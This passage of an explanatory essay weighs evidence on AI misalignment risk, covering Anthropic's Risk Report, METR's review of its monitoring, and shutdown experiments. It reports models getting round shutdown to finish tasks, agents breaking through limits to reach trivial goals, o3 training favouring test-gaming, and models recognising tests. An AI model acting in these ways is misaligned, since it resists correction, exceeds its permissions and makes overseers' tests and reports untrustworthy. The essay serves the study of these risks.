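A developer still has to make an overall judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low, partly because the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

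In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

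The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic would presumably have preferred a kinder verdict, so its right of veto is little reason to doubt this one.

If METR is right, the risk in 2026 is low because models have limited capabilities, and this protection will weaken with each more capable model. Developers would then need better evidence about their models' objectives, or better safeguards, to keep the risk from rising.

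### How far the evidence goes

The experiments bear most directly on premise 4. Models sometimes get round shutdown to finish a task, and agents with a trivial goal have broken through limits to reach it, so the incentive is not just theoretical. The rate at which models get round shutdown ranges from more than nine trials in ten, for some models given no instruction about shutdown, to almost none when the instruction is clear and signed. The experiments don't support the stronger claim that capable systems will resist whatever their developers do. In the tests with signed instructions, two of the lowest failure rates belonged to leading commercial models.

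These results also support MIRI's further claim that developers may fail to give a system the objective they intended. The o3 results are direct evidence of this, and are more worrying than a random error because training favoured an objective that makes tests less informative. Overall, the results provide much less evidence about premise 1, because a few models from a few companies cannot settle which goals are possible.

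The signature check is a small example, relevant to premise 2, of a constraint that does a great deal of good with very little downside. But none of these studies measured how much useful work a model loses by being easy to stop, and none had a correctable system compete with an uncorrectable one, which a test of premise 3 would require.

Premise 5 is about systems more capable than their overseers, so testing a system that people can still outwit provides only indirect evidence about it. The July incident comes closest to direct evidence. A person could have understood any single record of what the agents did, but there was too much to read, so the investigators depended on AI to tell them what other AI had done.
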